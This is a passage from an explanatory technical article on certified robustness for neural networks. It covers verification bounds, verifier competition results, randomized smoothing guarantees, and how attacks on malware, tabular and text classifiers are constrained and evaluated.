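$$m=(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-1)+0.3=1.3-2x_2$$

x₁ cancels out. The lowest margin is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.6, which proves that the network is robust on this input.

### When a unit could be on or off

In larger networks, some relu units can receive either negative or positive input within the budget. These units are undecided, so the margin is no longer a single linear formula. This happens in the example network if the second hidden unit becomes relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and the final constant becomes −0.25. The margin at (1, 0.5) is then 0.25, and the input to the second unit, v = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, ranges from −0.2 to 0.2.

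A method called CROWN encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If v ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, then

$$\alpha v\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(v)\;\le\;\frac{h\,(v-l)}{h-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The example subtracts the undecided unit, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line, which is 0.5v + 0.1. Substituting it gives

$$m\;\ge\;0.5x_1-1.5x_2+0.4$$

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, where it is −0.05. This is closer to the true minimum than IBP's −0.15 but still doesn't certify the input. In a deeper network, CROWN makes such substitutions layer by layer from the output back to the image. It then finds the lowest value of the resulting linear formula using the same dual norms that give a linear classifier's distance to an error. When a bound needs the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the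 slopes that give the best bound, and the bound stays sound even if it doesn't find them.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by treating the two cases separately:

- If v ≤ 0, the second unit is 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.05.
- If v ≥ 0, the second unit equals v and the margin is 1.25 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.05.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust on this input. If one case still had a negative bound, the verifier would split it again on another undecided unit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which computes these bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The β part uses the condition that defines each case, such as v ≤ 0, to compute the bound.

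### Exact methods and their cost

Integer programming describes the whole network with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. For an undecided unit with output y, the constraints are

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge v,\quad y\le hz,\quad y\le v-l(1-z),\quad z\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting z to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting z to 1 forces y to equal v. A solver then minimizes the margin under these constraints. If z could be any fraction between 0 and 1, the highest possible y would lie on CROWN's upper line, so the two methods differ only in whether they require z to be either 0 or 1 for each unit.

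Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat the same problem as one of logic. They try a combination of on and off states for the undecided units and check whether any permitted input produces that combination and causes an error. NeuralSAT, a verifier built this way, also records the contradictions it finds. For example, if two particular units can't both be on, it never tries that combination again.

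All these methods are complete but can take exponential time. With k undecided units there are up to 2^k cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Good bounds can rule out most cases early, but not always. One set of test problems in the competition encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem in computer science, as small relu networks, which shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

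Another set, ReluSplitter, shows that the undecided units themselves cause much of the difficulty. It rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing the function the network computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Better bounds have made small networks much faster to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 test problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

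### Training networks that are easier to verify

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack but not easy to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with EDAC, a newer variant of adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The network kept 72.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten test images in 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate, but at that speed the full test set would take almost four months.

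Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The usual bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which takes little more computation than running the network twice. Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues, citing earlier studies, attribute this to loss surfaces that are jagged and hard to optimize.

IBP has its own drawback. In the first example above, its bound was −0.1 although the true minimum was 0.1, so training on the bound would penalize a network that is already robust. Networks trained this way learn weights that keep the intervals narrow, at a cost in accuracy. Newer methods therefore soften the bound. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point and applies IBP only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

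$$L=(1-\tau)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Neither loss is a true upper bound, but this doesn't affect soundness, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

The table compares certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The IBP, EDAC and first MTL-IBP rows come from Mao and colleagues, and the 2026 rows from Ladner and colleagues. The last column is accuracy under attack for the older networks. For the 2026 networks, it is the share of images that were either certified or left undecided when α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

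| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | none of 10 images | 72.42% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | none of 10 images | 42.48% |
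| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026, wider network | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

Verification now limits progress at 2/255. The wider 2026 network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it might be more robust, since α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 1,433 of the 10,000 images without proving robustness or finding an adversarial example. Across six networks, two of them trained on a different dataset, 2,994 such timeouts used about 830 hours of computing.

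At 8/255, the verifier can determine whether an adversarial example exists for almost every image, so certified accuracy is low because the networks themselves have low robustness. Certified accuracy has hardly changed since 2021, when the best published IBP result was 34.97%, although clean accuracy has risen from 48.94% to 57.19%. The RobustBench leader has 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but much of its lead comes from its size and synthetic training images. On the seven-layer design, EDAC beats the best certified network by about 22 points in clean accuracy and more than five in accuracy under attack.

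Some of the reported progress in certified training also came from poor tuning of older methods. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the best newer methods led IBP by 0.52 points in published results. After Mao and colleagues tuned all of the methods with the same care, the lead shrank to 0.15 points.

Certified training also helps the verifier by leaving fewer units undecided. Mao and colleagues estimated how many were undecided by running 50 randomly altered copies of each image through the network and counting the units that switched between on and off. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many of these units as the EDAC network.

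### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach limits how far each layer can stretch a perturbation. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than Kr. When one layer feeds into the next, their constants multiply. If a network's margin at an input is m and the margin function has constant K, no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the answer.

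In the first example, the hidden layer multiplies ℓ2 distances by √2, relu never increases them, and the final subtraction multiplies them by at most √2. K is therefore 2, so the margin of 0.3 certifies an ℓ2 distance of 0.15. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 to two inputs has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.141, so this calculation also proves the original claim.

The calculation is rarely useful for an ordinary deep network. If ten layers can each triple a distance, K is 59,049. Lipschitz-bounded networks keep every layer's constant at or below 1, for example with weight matrices that only rotate their input. One run of the network then gives a certificate. If the whole list of logits has constant 1, the difference between two of them has constant √2, so the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2. LipSim, the perceptual distance described earlier, uses the same principle.

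The drawback is that the network can't respond sharply to small differences in the input, even where they matter. It also takes a large ℓ2 radius, 1.74, to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

### How reliable are the verifiers?

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how the other seven did on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which included image classifiers, malware detectors and power-grid models. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result.

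The organizers usually didn't know the right answers. They counted a proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refuted earned full points. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding, so the organizers scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth. The table gives results for the regular benchmarks.

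| Tool | Problems solved, strict scoring | Wrong results, strict scoring | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox tests sampled inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, so they count as failed attacks rather than certificates.

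Some serious errors did not affect the strict scores. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark with 200 problems, NNV came first with 190 reported proofs, even though α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the same problems. At least 19 of the proofs must therefore conflict with a counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV lost points for exactly 19 proofs and came last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts.

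The SoundnessBench benchmark contained 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any proof of robustness was wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 such proofs and CORA reported 18, yet strict scoring gave full points for all 30. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the team behind it also designed the benchmark.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong, because a slightly looser condition may have a counterexample when the original has none. The organizers changed the rule in 2026, so a counterexample must now stay exactly within the input limits, and it refutes another tool's proof only if it also meets the output condition exactly. A counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, so two tools can both score with contradictory answers.

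Eleven teams entered 13 tools that year, and the competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems with one wrong result. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved and no recorded wrong results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong results and nnenum had 58. Agate had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

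SuperSimple, a baseline that uses PGD and CROWN-style bounds without branching, found 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,982. The gap somewhat overstates the value of branching, because several benchmarks excluded problems that plain CROWN could solve.

### What a certificate leaves out

Each certificate covers only one input, so a company that wants certificates for a deployed network has to run the verifier on every new image. Nobody has labeled these images, so the verifier can prove that small changes won't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

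A certificate also covers only the stated norm and budget. In the first example, the proof holds for changes of up to 0.1 in each input, but raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.15 and leaving x₁ unchanged causes an error.

Rounding can invalidate a proof even for the stated input and distance. Many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose the first example's network adds 10⁸ to its margin, then subtracts 10⁸, then subtracts 0.05. In exact arithmetic, the result is at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 for every permitted input, so a verifier can prove robustness. But near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding the margin has no effect and the computer always gets −0.05, which gives the wrong class.

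This network would not arise by accident, but it shows that a proof can be correct for a formula and still fail for the program that runs it. In ordinary networks, rounding matters mainly when the margin is very close to zero, as with the 2025 counterexamples that worked on only some computers. The order of additions can differ between processors and software libraries, so a proof for one setup may not hold exactly on another.

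A verifier can guard against errors in its own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers use. The competition's organizers want to eventually require proofs that can be checked independently, which would also expose bugs in the verifiers.

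## How does random noise give a guarantee?

The verifiers in the previous section follow a perturbation through every layer, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network f at all. It builds a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

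Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. The guarantee covers only g, so f may be as fragile as before.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derived a guarantee of this kind from differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of results. Here the image is the database and its pixels are the records. The method, PixelDP, gave the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but the radii it certified were much smaller than they needed to be.

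### From votes to a distance

An input with a score of 1 under the earlier linear classifier, s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b, lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of this input stays on the correct side with probability Φ(0.2/0.25) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 78.8%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Someone who knows only σ and that 78.8% of the copies are classified correctly can reverse the calculation to recover the distance, 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.788) = 0.2.

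Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the backward calculation is safe for every classifier. If f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability p > 1/2, then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The density of copies at a point z changes by the factor

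$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

which grows in the direction of δ. Suppose we may choose where f answers A, as long as that region holds a share p of the original cloud. To lose as many votes as possible after the shift, we should fill the region with the points whose density falls most. Those are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.) With this region, the share of votes for A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and no other f with the same p does worse. The share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

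Nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because f might be linear. If 99% of the copies agree and σ = 0.25, the theorem gives a radius of 0.58, while the PixelDP condition gives about 0.14. For a particular f, the certified radius can still be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere but has a certified radius close to zero.

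### How many noisy copies does a certificate take?

For a neural network, p has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p from the count, with a probability of at most α = 0.001 that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

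The copies in step 2 have to be fresh, because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to have an inflated count in that sample.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p after a unanimous vote is α^(1/n).

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
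| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. For a given σ and number of copies, certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a fixed radius, however robust the model is. The main ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues has a mistake here. It lists 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2 for a model with σ = 0.5, which can't certify any radius above 1.91. In their appendix, the 19% belongs to the model with σ = 1, which has a clean accuracy of 44%, compared with 57% for the σ = 0.5 model.

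### Why the guarantee is weak under ℓ∞

On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.95 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.95/55.4, or about 4.4/255. On a resized ImageNet image, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees about 0.6/255.

Changing the noise doesn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each of the d input values from the same symmetric distribution. For p > 2, they proved that the largest ℓp radius anyone can certify shrinks at least as fast as

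$$\frac{\sigma}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}$$

which is σ/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

The argument uses a classifier whose output depends only on the sum of all the input values. Independent noise mostly cancels when added up, so the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, or 13.9 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 moves the sum by 96, almost seven standard deviations. A certificate based on vote shares has to hold for every classifier with those shares, including this one.

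The result assumes a fixed σ, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling the resolution allows σ to double, and the ℓ2 radius with it. Because √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The ImageNet experiments stop at σ = 1, where 100,000 noisy copies can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 3.81. Covering the customary ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, so none of these models can certify any image at that budget through the ℓ2 radius.

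*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) says that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks with 1/√d. The upper bound it quotes is 5/√d times roughly the length of a typical noise vector. For Gaussian noise this length is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound is about 5σ.

High dimension can also weaken the ℓ2 guarantee. At σ = 0.25, nearly every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lands about 13.9 away from the original. If f gives the right class only within a ball of radius 10 around the image, it misclassifies almost all the copies, even though no perturbation shorter than 10 fools it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that for bounded regions like this, the largest certified radius falls as the dimension grows.

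### Removing the noise first

The base network has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 77% at σ = 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model and passed it to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure also adds noise, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result, but here the vote gives a proof that holds against any adaptive attack within the radius. Dividing DiffPure's noisy image, √α x + √(1−α) n, by √α gives x plus Gaussian noise with σ² = (1−α)/α, so each σ corresponds to one step of the diffusion process.

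The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius. The third row takes the best earlier result at each radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 22% | 2% | – | 16% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Best before diffusion denoising | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.8% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% |
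| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |

Denoising helps most at small radii. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet table, an earlier method is slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2, although they describe theirs as the best up to a radius of 2. They suggest that with heavy noise the diffusion model invents content from another class. They denoise in a single step because the usual random multi-step process also adds sharp but false details. A deterministic multi-step method did better than a single step. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

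Part of the ImageNet gain probably comes from the classifier, which had 88.6% clean accuracy. Extra data mattered less on CIFAR-10, where a classifier trained only on that dataset and fine-tuned on denoised images still reached 76.7% at 0.25 and 63.8% at 0.5.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers all ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255, so the 65.5% certified accuracy at that radius also holds at 2/255. This is about level with the best deterministic result in the previous section (66.04%), and clean accuracy is higher (91.2% against 83.54%). Deterministic methods do better at 8/255, where they certify about 35% of the images. Covering 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the models of Cohen and colleagues certify at most 14% of the images at that radius.

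### A different noise level for each image

Each entry in the table is the best result across several noise levels, so no single model achieves a whole row. The ImageNet model that reaches 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0, while the model that reaches 54.3% at 1.0 reaches 67.8% at 0.5.

Choosing σ separately for each image would avoid this compromise, but the theorem assumes that σ stays the same when the attacker changes the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this problem with two smoothed models. The first selects the noise level, and its choice is certified not to change within some radius. The second classifies the image at that noise level, and its answer has its own certified radius. The combined guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most α/2, so the combined guarantee is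 wrong with probability at most α.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. (A relative gain of 15.6% would raise 50% to 57.8%.) On ImageNet, the gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. These gains are useful, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only small attacks and reducing clean accuracy.

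### What a certificate costs

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with diffusion denoising takes about two minutes on a newer processor.

Researchers therefore often certify only a small sample. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images, so their 49% certified accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The possibility of wrong certificates has a smaller effect. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, their correction lowers the 49% to about 48%.

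*RRISE* reduces the computation needed by training a second network to predict the vote and calibrating its predictions on held-out data. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally hold on average over images like those in the calibration set. That is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image, especially if an attacker chooses the images.

### When the certificate doesn't match the system

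Classifying 100,000 noisy copies per answer takes too much computation for a deployed system. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and got 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. Their system abstains when no class is clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of the images.

The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so it doesn't fully cover this system. Suppose an attacker stays within the certified radius but lowers the correct class's share to 55%, with the rest going to one other class. The ideal vote is still correct. But with 100 copies the system answers only if the split is at least 67 to 33, so it abstains about 99% of the time. With ten copies even a unanimous vote fails the test at α = 0.001, since a fair coin lands the same way ten times in a row with probability 0.002. If the developer drops the test and takes a simple majority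 of ten, the vote is wrong 26% of the time and tied 23% of the time.

An evaluator can allow for this by certifying a larger vote share. The correct class keeps at least 80% of the ideal vote within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)). If 100,000 copies vote unanimously at σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.74 instead of 0.95. Anywhere within it, a system with 100 copies answers correctly more than 99% of the time.

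An average radius can also hide much weaker guarantees for some images. When Jung and Szyller smoothed a CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, its mean certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images but 0.061 on their mislabelled canaries. Small radii were likely for images so close to a decision boundary, but the average for ordinary images would overstate the guarantee for a user with images like these.

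A more serious error is to discard some noisy copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence, and put the vote share among the rest into the usual formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a counterexample with one input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which get class 0, and copies above 1, which get class 1. For an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the predicted class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The paper also confirms label changes inside radii computed this way for AuditVotes, a published method with such a filter.

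The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total. In the example, class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%. The version of the theorem that uses both shares gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.184)-\Phi^{-1}(0.136)\big)=\frac{-0.9+1.1}{2}=0.1,$$

exactly the distance to the boundary.

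## What replaces distance for programs, text and language models?

An attacker can raise a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51, but no such small step exists between two words or between two instructions in a program. Most random changes also stop a program from working or make a table invalid. Evaluators therefore need limits other than ε. With language models, where the attacker may write any prompt, they also need a criterion other than a wrong label for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

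### Programs that must still run

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions an Android app requests and the web addresses it contains. Changing the list is easy, but an attacker has to deliver a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the programs the problem space and the lists the feature space. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that turning a changed list back into a program is hard because the conversion can't be reversed, the new program has to keep working, and a valid change to the program tends to alter other features.

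Pierazzi and colleagues ask evaluators to state four constraints on the attacker:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can do to the program, such as adding code but not removing any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the program must still do. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so evaluators check this with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
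- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

If a program's original features are x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the altered program has the features x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects of the change. For example, adding one function call may require other code that the call depends on. These side effects can make the program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

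Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a program can evade the detector only if some feature list within the attacker's limits also evades it. A proof of robustness in feature space therefore also holds for real programs, provided that it covers every change in features a real program could produce. A successful attack in feature space may not work on real programs, because there may be no working program with those features.

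Researchers tested two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, by adding code from harmless apps to malware. They used 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had caught and 4,108 that Sec-SVM had caught. Every altered app evaded detection, not counting those on which the code-editing software crashed. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to edit.

Both detectors add up feature weights, but Sec-SVM spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Suppose an app has a score of 3 and counts as harmless below zero. If each harmless feature has a weight of −1, the attacker has to add four of them. If no weight can go below −0.25, the attacker has to add at least 13. Measured by the number of changed features, the second detector looks about three times as robust. But if one piece of borrowed code brings in all 13 features, the attacker's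 work hardly increases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that ℓp distances overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

One possible remedy is a classifier whose malware score cannot fall when someone adds features. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which this constraint reduced the detection rate by an average of 13% and caused many false alarms.

### Table entries that must agree

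Banks and insurers often classify rows of a table, and the entries in a row depend on one another. An interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months has a monthly payment of 500. If an attack lowers the payment to 300 and leaves the other entries alone, a simple consistency check will reject the row. *TabularBench* (2024) points out that the system may compute further features from the attacker's entries, so one change can affect several inputs to the model.

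Many studies leave these dependencies out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies, of which 38 enforced structural rules such as permitted ranges, 33 specified which entries an attacker could change, and 28 enforced relations between entries. Only 13 did all three.

An attack that leaves out a constraint can produce impossible rows and make a model look weaker than it is. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every altered input is valid. Constraints that are too strict make the model look stronger, as does a search that handles valid constraints badly. *CaFA* (2025) describes earlier researchers who found few errors under data-integrity constraints and concluded that the constraints increase robustness. CaFA's own attack enforces such constraints and is designed to need little attacker effort. The paper reports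 more successful attacks, with less effort, than leading methods.

The size of a change is hard to define because it depends on both what the change costs the attacker and whether a bank employee would notice it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) keeps the ℓ2 norm because nobody had checked the proposed alternatives against human judgement or compared them with each other.

### Sentences that must keep their meaning

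Two different sentences are never indistinguishable the way two images can be. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the limits on text attacks into four kinds: the attack must keep the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, or avoid making a reader suspect tampering. The right choice depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a copied essay to pass a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone sharing a document illegally can make visible changes because its readers don't mind them.

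Many attacks replace words with synonyms and use a program to check that the meaning is the same. The program turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The attack keeps a change if the similarity is above a threshold. Morris and colleagues show that text can pass this test even when its meaning is very different from the original. One attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

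A simplified calculation shows how such a sentence can pass. Suppose a sentence vector is the average of ten word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word with an unrelated one leaves nine in common, so the cosine similarity is 0.9 whatever the new word means. In a text of 100 words it is 0.99. Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but they also compress a sentence into one vector, and changing a single word can reverse the sentence's meaning.

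The search makes this worse. It tries many replacements and keeps those that fool the classifier and pass the check, so it tends to find the check's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats inputs that fool the similarity model as adversarial examples in their own right. LPIPS, the neural measure of image similarity, has the same weakness.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered text preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and considered 4 the minimum for a valid attack. Two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words.

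When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from invalid examples. Loose thresholds had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack's search did better once both had to satisfy the same constraints.

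Evaluators can correct for this by having people check the results. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts only altered sentences that readers judge to have the same meaning as the originals. If an attack fools a classifier on 80 of 100 sentences and readers accept 30 of those 80, the real rate is 30%.

### Certificates for edit distance

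Edit distance is easier to compute than similarity of meaning. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. *RS-Del* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to this distance by deleting parts of the input at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The classifier labels many shortened copies, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

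Although the method only deletes, its certificate covers all three kinds of edit. Suppose each word disappears with probability p and the attacker replaces r words. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of those positions, and what remains is the same for the original and the altered text. At worst, the altered text loses the correct vote in every other case. If the correct class had a vote share of s, it therefore keeps at least

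$$s-(1-p^{r})$$

and the answer can't change while this is above one half. The same bound holds for r insertions, r deletions or any mixture of r edits.

If s is 99%, deleting half of the words certifies no edits, deleting 90% certifies six, and deleting 99% certifies 66. The harm from deletion depends on the length of the input. At a deletion rate of 99%, a program of a million bytes keeps about 10,000 of them, while a review of 20 words loses all its words in 82% of the copies.

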